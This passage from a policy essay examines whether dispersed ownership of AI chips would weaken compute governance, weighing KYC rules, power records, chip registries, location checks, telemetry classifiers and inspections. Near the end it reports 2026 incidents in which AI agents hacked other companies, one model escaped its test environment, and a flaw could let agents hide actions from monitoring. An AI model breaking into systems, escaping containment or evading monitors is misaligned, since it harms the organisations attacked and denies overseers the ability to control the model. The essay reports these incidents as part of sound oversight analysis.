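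The rule may not survive in its present form either. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that the export regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, and that BIS supported a bill to give it power over such sales. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so a court might decide that BIS has exceeded its authority. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

One part of the rule could make ownership of AI compute less dispersed. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This makes the chips easier for American officials to track, and it also leaves American companies owning more of the chips.

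### What small providers can afford

Egan and Heim expect KYC to be cheap because it would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. A much wider duty can be expensive, as it is in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

Much of the cost of checking customers doesn't depend on a provider's size, because even a small provider needs somebody who understands the rules and can investigate a suspicious customer. Suppose this costs $1 million a year. A provider that rents out 29,000 H100s all year at $2 per hour earns about $508 million, so it would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance. A provider with 290 H100s earns about $5.1 million and would spend 20%. If small providers like this owned all the world's AI chips, compliance would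 cost $55 billion a year in total, compared with $550 million if the larger ones did. The $1 million is a guess, but the hundredfold difference doesn't depend on it.

Governments could exempt small providers. Heim and colleagues more or less assume this, and want to regulate only companies that can support very large AI projects. That makes sense while those companies hold most of the chips, but in a dispersed market the same exemption could cover most of the world's compute. Without an exemption, the cost of checking customers could drive small providers out of business. Heim and colleagues recognise that know-your-customer rules might strengthen the largest cloud companies for this reason, and propose that public agencies help develop free software for the technical checks.

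Free software would help with measurement, which is already the easy part, but checking identities and following up on alarms requires staff. Small providers could pay a specialist company to do this work, and they could skip most of it for customers who rent only a few chips. Deciding which small rentals to examine more closely would still be hard, because a small part of a large training run may look much like an ordinary job until someone adds the parts together.

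Small providers might be more willing than large ones to report a customer. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has a reason to help it hide things. An independent provider with thousands of customers wouldn't have that incentive, but a small one might get half its income from one customer and be just as reluctant to report it.

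### Owners who use their own chips

All of these checks depend on the provider and the customer being separate. When Google or Meta trains a model in its own data centre, the same company owns the chips, does the training and keeps the records. Heim and colleagues don't think a company should be able to avoid the rules by calling its use "internal". Besides requiring the company to keep records, they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator. With a handful of such companies, inspectors could visit every one.

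Dispersed ownership could greatly increase the number of organisations in this position. An organisation that owns 2,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days without renting any compute. The world's stock of chips could equip about 5,500 organisations of that size. Cloud companies would have nothing to report about these runs, even if every one of them checked its customers perfectly.

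If an organiser pays a hundred small owners to pool their chips, it is their customer, and each owner could be required to ask who it is and what it is training. The owners might do this badly, but there would at least be contracts and payments to examine. If the owners contribute their chips for free, or in return for a share of the finished model, it is much less clear that anyone is a customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) law could count the organiser as one anyway, but it would not help if the owners all agreed not to ask.

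## How can chips be found when no cloud provider is watching?

When owners train on their own chips, or lend them to one another without asking questions, officials have to find the hardware itself. They can look for it from outside, make owners declare it, track it from the factory, collect readings from the chips, send inspectors or reward people who come forward. Some of these methods detect only sites the size of a factory. Others could in principle account for a single chip, but most of those need records or equipment that governments don't have yet.

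### Power records and satellite images

Rahman thinks nobody can hide a data centre big enough for frontier training, because grid operators can see how much power it draws and satellites can photograph it. Infrared cameras can also pick up its heat. Smaller sites are much harder to spot. The table uses the earlier figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and leaves out cooling.

| Site | H100s | Power | American homes using as much |
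|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cluster covered by the 2023 executive order | 100,000 | 128 megawatts | 100,000 |
| A whole run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 37 megawatts | 30,000 |
| One of a hundred owners sharing that run | 290 | 370 kilowatts | 300 |
| Scher and colleagues' limit for registration | 16 | 20 kilowatts | 17 |

Electricity companies already meter sites of all these sizes, but it is hard to tell which readings are unusual. A new customer drawing 37 megawatts has to explain why it needs the power, but 370 kilowatts is ordinary for a business. Training can use even less. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts.

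Power records don't reveal what the electricity is for, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that climate simulations and financial modelling can look much like AI training, and that no published study has measured how often officials would confuse them. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how small a site power records could reliably identify. The method burdens innocent owners very little unless a false alarm leads to an inspection.

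Malaysia may soon test whether disclosure rules can help officials find chips. American officials suspect that restricted chips have been passing through the country to China. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, proposed requiring data-centre operators to disclose where their facilities are, who runs them, how many GPUs they bring in and how much power they use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Officials could then compare power use with the number of chips.

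Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why power use can't give an exact chip count. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, but chips don't always draw their rated power, and officials would also need to know how much of a site's power goes to cooling and other equipment. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw 7 megawatts at their rated power. If the whole site used 1 megawatt for months, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. If it used 6 megawatts, the meter wouldn't show whether a thousand chips were missing.

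### Cluster reporting

Officials can learn about less conspicuous sites by requiring owners to declare them. The Commerce Department's proposal for carrying out President Biden's order kept the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. (Rahman gives the minimum network link speed as 300 gigabits per second, three times the figure in the order.) The world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 would have filled only about 160 clusters of that size. A threshold this high spares small owners the burden of reporting, but it also leaves officials without information about them.

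The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would make owners register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. The limit in the order is about 6,300 times higher. The treaty would have covered every participant in training Covenant-72B, since each needed at least eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s by Rahman's figures for that generation of chips. But it could require registering up to a million clusters worldwide, many of them in universities and small companies that train nothing dangerous.

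Even with this limit, clusters too small to register could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP for about $31 million in Rahman's simulation, and one of 10^26 FLOP for $3.8 billion. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller run, but very few organisations could afford the larger one, and those that could would have trouble keeping the purchases secret.

Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A limit on speed alone understates how useful chips with a lot of memory for their speed are for training. He would therefore also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that an unregistered run of 10^25 FLOP would then cost about 50% more, and that a developer would need roughly five times as many sites to get an equally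 good model.

Rahman expects the burden on innocent owners to be low, because an ordinary server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But chips are changing quickly, and a server with eight B200s has about 1,536 gigabytes, which exceeds the memory limit as well as the speed limit. A fixed limit would cover more ordinary buyers as they replaced their equipment. Governments could raise it, but that would defeat part of its purpose, because newer servers can train larger models.

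Cluster reporting also depends on owners telling the truth. It gives officials a list of honest owners and grounds to punish anyone they later find missing from it. To find owners who didn't report, officials need information from someone else.

### Chip registries

Sellers could give a chip registry the names of their buyers, and the registry could be used to find holdings of any size. Innocent owners would have to report each chip they bought, sold or scrapped.

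A registry can begin at the factory, so dispersed ownership affects it less than it affects most alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced kinds of chips in 2023. Spreading the finished chips among a million owners wouldn't change the number of plants, but it would increase the number of later sales that owners have to report, and used chips can change hands several times.

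The registry would have to be very nearly complete. If it covered 95% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the missing 5% would be 800,000, enough for 27 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Someone would still have to gain control of the 29,000 missing chips needed for one run, which might be difficult if they were scattered among unrelated owners. Rahman points out that training on scattered chips is less efficient, so a developer would need even more of them.

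Governments are far from having such records. On 1 December, Johari told Malaysia's parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, so the problem is already serious even where ownership hasn't dispersed to small owners.

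Malaysia's proposed disclosure law would fill only part of the gap. Operators would have to declare only GPUs covered by American export controls, and the government doesn't expect to put the bill to parliament until 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, says many operators rent out floor space and electricity to companies that bring their own chips, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. A registry would therefore need to list the chips' owner as well as the building's operator.

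### What smuggled chips reveal about tracking

Chip smuggling is the best available evidence on how well governments can track hardware that people want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate.

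These numbers are uncertain. Extrapolating from known cases, the think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. But even Epoch AI's lowest figure would be enough for ten simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP if one developer had all the chips. American officials lost track of that much compute even though they were trying hard to control where it went.

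Customs records provide partial evidence of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with chip smuggling, but smuggled chips may not explain all of it. In November 2026 Johari said he had yet to see documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that officials would check shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Those manifests may not show the exports if Malaysia never recorded them.

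Comparing two countries' trade figures places no burden on innocent owners, and it can reveal a large flow that neither country would notice alone. But Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, when some of the shipments were more than a year old. The figures also give only a dollar total, without names or addresses, and they don't cover chips that change hands within one country.

The smuggling estimates probably make tracking ordinary small owners look harder than it would be, since most of them would have no reason to hide. Smugglers try to avoid notice, and American inspectors can't follow the chips into China. There was also no full registry of chips for smugglers to evade. The estimates do show that having a few big sellers and strict export rules isn't enough to keep track of chips after the first sale.

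### Location verification

Governments could instead have the chips report their own locations. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

**greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server (300,000 kilometres per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). Measurements from several servers narrow down the location. But each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so the method is much better at showing which country a chip is in than which building.

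*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already have secure hardware that could support it. Rahman is less optimistic about chips people already own, because many lack the firmware the checks require. Officials would have a blind spot until those chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

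The United States may soon require something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism that can reveal whether they have been diverted. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

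The act might not lead to much tracking. Its draft allows inspections, statements from the companies concerned or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's own statement is much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, and the version that a House committee passed in March gave it up to a year to decide.

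Chip makers have given different answers about whether location signals are practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but it has since announced that it will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

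Customers install Nvidia's monitoring software themselves, and it can't switch a chip off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much about smuggling, since customers could decline to use it. That was fair while the software was voluntary. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia didn't even receive location data from every customer that had installed it.

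The new requirement makes the software more useful, but coverage is still small. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts it at just over 100,000 GPUs. If those were all H100s, they would be about 0.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The requirement also applies only to companies that rent out chips outside the United States. Nvidia's announcement doesn't cover organisations that buy chips for their own use, which are the owners that cloud checks miss.

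Location data would help detect dangerous training runs only if it were used for more than export control. A chip in an approved country passes the test under the Chip Security Act whether it runs alone or with 29,000 others. To find a large run, officials would have to combine the locations with ownership records and look for groups of chips under common control.

### Readings from inside the machine

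Neither ownership nor location reveals what a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to tell whether a chip was training a model, using measurements that Nvidia's chips already produce. They recorded nine of these every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was, without looking at the model or its data. Their 1,404 test runs, on nine types of chip, included training, running finished models and unrelated work such as video rendering and scientific simulation.

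It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else. This works partly because the backward pass makes training on a piece of text take about three times as much energy as running the model on it, and a developer can't train the model without that difference.

Earlier in 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari did so over five rounds, disguising training in 20 different ways and improving the classifier after each round. It was right about 95% of the time on new kinds of disguise, excluding attacks designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. It detected between 43% and 87% of those. It caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips.

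Still, the same two people designed both the disguises and the defence, and they used at most eight chips at a time. A determined developer might think of a disguise they didn't. The classifier also detects only training, so it can't distinguish a chip in a dangerous run from one in a student's project. If officials monitored a million small clusters that weren't training models, a 3.1% error rate would produce 31,000 false alarms, and officials would also have to sort through all the harmless training.

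When a customer rents chips, the cloud provider can take the readings itself. An owner who trains on its own chips controls all the software, so a regulator would need guarantees from the hardware. The hardware would have to stop the owner from changing the readings, sign them so that nobody can substitute others in transit, and let the regulator confirm that the monitoring program is the original. Rahman and Tajdari leave building such hardware to others, so their detection rates don't yet apply to private owners.

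### Inspections

An inspector can count the chips, check their serial numbers and ask to see what they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work that found no technical obstacles to regular data-centre inspections. Inspections can cover a site of any size if officials know its address, but staffing and the disruption to owners limit their use.

Inspecting every site would take many more people if ownership were dispersed. A team that inspected two sites a week would get through about 100 a year. If 550 owners each had 29,000 H100s at one site, six teams could visit them all every year. If 55,000 owners each had 290, annual visits would take 550 teams. The best-known precedent involved far fewer inspections. Rahman reports that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

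Random visits would be a better use of inspectors. Suppose 100 of the 55,000 owners take part in a secret run, and inspectors visit 5% of all owners during it. The chance that they visit at least one participant is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The more sites a run uses, the more likely inspectors are to visit one. But they would also have to recognise the run when they got there. If they did so in one out of ten visits to participants, the chance of exposing the run would fall to 39%. Rahman thinks even one site could provide evidence about the rest, but concedes that proving a site belongs to a larger run may be difficult.

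The visits also need to be a surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House committee's version requires only "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a predictable schedule. The objection is sound, because chips are much easier to move than a missile silo, so a visit the owner expects is weaker evidence than a surprise one. However, Rehman has no legal training, and the Commerce Department could presumably write stricter rules than the act requires.

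Nvidia plans its own physical checks after delivery, though TechRadar reports that it hasn't disclosed the procedures or the penalties. Others may not trust a seller's checks. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, of diverting chips, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American and Singaporean investigators had been examining the company for more than a year when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there.

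### Why more sites mean more people who could talk

The organiser of a training run has to find each site, arrange its electricity, and order, install and repair its servers. A small team can do this out of sight at a single data centre. In Rahman's simulation, an unregistered run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 4,000 sites. That would take a far larger workforce, and every purchase would leave a record with a supplier, a bank or a landlord.

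If each person involved has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the run, the chance that somebody does is 1% with ten people and 98% with 4,000. The real chances would be lower, since most electricians and delivery drivers would know only that they were working on another server room. Low registration limits are still useful even if some developers ignore them, because a developer who wants to stay below a low limit has to make more purchases and involve more people who might report the run.

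Rewards could make people more likely to report illegal chip exports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026 and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also protect them from retaliation and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill is modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which Rahman says has recovered billions of dollars. Rewards require no new hardware, so they could start immediately and cover chips of any age.

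However, the act covers exports, not training. Rahman would like a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. It would need larger fines than the AI laws currently impose, since 10% to 30% of California's $1 million maximum is only $100,000 to $300,000. That may not be enough for somebody who expects never to work in the industry again.

Rahman's argument about staff and purchases assumes that one developer sets up all the sites, so it is considerably weaker when ownership is already dispersed. If thousands of organisations have bought chips for ordinary reasons, they have already hired the staff and paid the suppliers. A group that pools those chips for a secret run may need no new buildings or servers. More people could still notice something, but investigators would have fewer unusual purchases to follow. The best chance of discovery would then be an owner who knew what the run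 was for and objected.

### How the measures work together

Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against private groups and governments, and by how much it would burden people who aren't doing distributed training.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
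| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. The ratings are his judgement and don't come from trials. He rates limits on internet speed as highly effective against private groups, but elsewhere in the paper he calls them "likely ineffective". The "low" burden ratings seem plausible when few organisations own many chips. With a million small owners, registration and inspections would affect far more people who had done nothing wrong.

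No single measure needs to catch everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), which Rahman draws on, proposes six independent layers of verification, including monitoring built into the chips, whistleblower programmes and conventional intelligence work such as tracing payments and purchases. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%.

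The chance of exposing the run depends heavily on whether the layers are independent. Inspectors need addresses, location checks need a list of chips that are expected to respond, and built-in monitoring needs chips that somebody has enrolled. A good registry could supply all of this, but a chip missing from it might escape all three. If four of the six layers relied on the registry, only two would work for unregistered chips, and the chance of exposing the run would fall to 51%. Whistleblowers and financial investigators are especially valuable because they can find chips that aren't on any list.

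Governments are harder to catch than private groups. Rahman rates no measure above medium against governments. He rates whistleblower programmes low because one country's programme can't easily reach people who work for another government. Spreading compute across many countries would therefore put more chips in places where the government could turn inspectors away, or might be running the secret project itself.

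## How much visibility would be lost even if compute stayed concentrated?

Officials will lose sight of some dangerous training runs even if the same five companies still own most of the chips. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, anyone can build on a published model, and a model's abilities now depend more on computing done after the main training run. Dispersed ownership would add to these losses. It also isn't obvious how much concentration has helped oversight so far.

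### The same ability takes less compute every year

Training gets cheaper as chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify pictures from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of more efficient training. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone. So more developers gain a given ability over time, but those with the most compute usually stay ahead and encounter new dangers first.

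If the efficiency of algorithms improves by a constant factor each year, then:

**compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^t**

Even if chip ownership doesn't change, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 3^2) in two years, given the threefold yearly gain that Seferis and Fist cite. The run would then need about 3,200 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and would cost about $15 million instead of $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The compute required would fall below the threshold that Egan and Heim suggested for customer checks after a year and a half, and below the European Union's after 2.1 years.

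The threefold figure is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how these rates would affect a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 |
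| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

At the highest rate, compute governance would mostly stop working for today's abilities within two years, because a server with eight chips would be enough to train them and nobody can monitor every such server. That rate seems too extreme to plan around, but direct measurements don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute at different times and finds yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale of ability, with a median of about 0.4.

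Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains depend on the size of the run. A new method might save most of the compute in a very large run but hardly any in a small one. Researchers measured progress over a period when the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have come from larger runs. If so, 10^25 FLOP might not be enough in two years, and today's abilities would take longer to reach small groups.

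The delay matters because it gives officials time to prepare. If efficiency triples each year, a developer whose compute stays at a tenth of the leader's present amount reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it takes 1.3 years. Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find with governments, so that others can build defences before the abilities spread. They think oversight of these developers can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time. The leaders' own runs should stay easy to see for longer, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

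The original AlphaFold, the predecessor of the protein model AlphaFold 2, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in three days. If a specialised biological model trained with that little compute were dangerous, a compute threshold wouldn't catch it, whether ownership of compute was concentrated or dispersed.

Spreading a 10^26 FLOP training run for a general model over a hundred owners reduces the largest holding that an inspector could find from 29,000 H100s to 290. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the whole run would need only 290 H100s after 4.2 years, and a single owner could hold them all. For abilities that already exist, dispersal therefore mostly brings forward a loss of visibility that efficiency would cause anyway.

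The effects of dispersal and efficiency gains also multiply. After those 4.2 years, a hundred owners would need only about three H100s each, well below even the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues proposed for registration. So few chips might not have enough memory to be useful, but better methods could change that too. Concentration also makes it easier to recover the visibility lost to efficiency gains. If a few cloud companies own nearly all the chips, officials can lower the threshold and ask the same companies about more of their customers, without having to find many more owners as they would if thousands of companies owned the chips.

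### Published models save others the training

A group that starts from a published model can skip the original training run, and the model is easy to get. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about a terabyte. A file that size takes about four and a half hours to download at 500 megabits per second, and it fits in the memory of one server with eight B200s.

Further training needs more chips than that, but still very few. If a published model took 10^25 FLOP to train and a group uses 1% as much to give it a new ability, the group needs 10^23 FLOP, or 29 H100s for 100 days. Officials searching for the large run would be too late, because the original developer had already completed it openly. The 1% is only an example, and some abilities would surely take more. As further training becomes more efficient, the group would need less compute.

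Concentrated ownership doesn't prevent companies from publishing their models. Meta, one of the five companies with the most chips, published Llama 2 in 2023. A policy on publishing models would therefore protect visibility in a way that no policy on chip ownership could. Theft would have the same effect as publication, except that fewer people would have the model at first.

Barnett rates both the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. These are his own judgements, in a paper about keeping open the option of halting AI development, but they seem right. Officials might eventually find missing hardware, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a model is gone, particularly since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

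### More of the computing happens after training

Inference is the computing needed to run a finished model. Developers have found that models often do better on hard problems when they use more inference for each answer, for example by working through many steps first. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that increasing inference by a factor of ten can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of three to ten.

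Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, four of them are worth 81 to 10,000 times as much. The model would then match one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and Ord's figure is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But gains often level off after inference has grown by a few hundred or a few thousand times, so the upper part of the range is doubtful.

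A threshold based on training would put this model in the wrong category. The usual checks on chips might not help either, because separate requests can run at different sites without fast links between them. Ord therefore expects customer checks and data centre monitoring to become less effective. Software that looks for training, such as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, could correctly report that no training was happening.

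But this trend helps officials in one way. If each answer takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Someone who stole or downloaded the model would need a lot of hardware to use it at scale, and in a concentrated market would probably have to rent that hardware from a large company. This doesn't help with someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a pathogen.

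Developers can also use inference to improve their own models. They let a model spend a long time on each problem, train a new version to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new version. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and within 36 hours it overtook the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord wasn't sure the method would work for language models, where progress might soon level off. If it does work, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing.

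The company in that case could be using a single data centre that officials had already visited, so Ord wants developers to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He would keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute, and he suggests adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models designed to use a lot of inference.

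### What officials could see of the big companies in 2026

In 2026 several of the largest developers lost control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. They are fair evidence that even well-known companies with well-known data centres are not easy to oversee.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing the records of 141,000 past test runs. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, but Google didn't disclose this until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. The companies may have told officials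 before they told the public.

Sometimes even the developer had an incomplete view of what its agents were doing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

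Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's law didn't apply to the OpenAI attack, and that state senator Scott Wiener blames the governor's veto of an earlier, broader bill. Developers must report incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They don't have to report a model breaking into another company's computers if that is all it does. They have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time.

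Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. That would fill a gap, because several of the break-ins happened during tests.

These cases show that an official can know where a data centre is, who owns it and how much electricity it draws, and still not know what the models inside are doing. To find out, the official would need access to the developer's records and staff, whoever owned the chips. None of the cases was a hidden training run, so they don't prove that officials would miss one. A run of 10^26 FLOP keeps 29,000 chips busy for months, while an agent can break into a company using a tiny fraction of a data centre's capacity, with no visible effect on its power use.

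### What a few developers could decide by themselves

The best evidence for concentration also comes from that year. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI used it to look for other ways its agents could escape.

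Anthropic went further without an incident to prompt it. In September, its chief executive had called on developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. This is a real sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

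A hundred developers seem unlikely to do anything similar. If each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance of all agreeing would be 77% with five developers and 0.6% with a hundred. Real developers influence one another, so the second figure is too low. But with a hundred developers, one that paused would still have many more rivals to worry about, and officials would have many more pauses to verify.

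These pauses have limits. The companies chose when to stop and restart. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Amodei thinks voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

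The laws Amodei wants depend even more on there being few developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that his rules would apply only to frontier companies. Regulators could block a training run, and every company would have to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. He prefers capability limits to compute caps. He thinks a complete halt is neither possible nor desirable, and his company, Anthropic, would probably find these rules easier to follow than a newcomer would. METR has been evaluating Anthropic's models and safety practices since October. An evaluator like this could have noticed many of the problems of 2026 much earlier, but there aren't enough qualified people to put a team in each of hundreds of companies.

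No American law yet requires any of these pauses. The accord that the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), but a White House group has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals in Congress that would set up a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which they say would formalise what the Trump administration already does. California published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

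All of this supports having few developers, which isn't quite the same as having few chip owners. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and neither needed the owners' permission to stop. A pause would work just as well if they rented from a thousand owners. Dispersed ownership would threaten this kind of restraint only if it also led to many more developers capable of frontier training.

### Compared with what?

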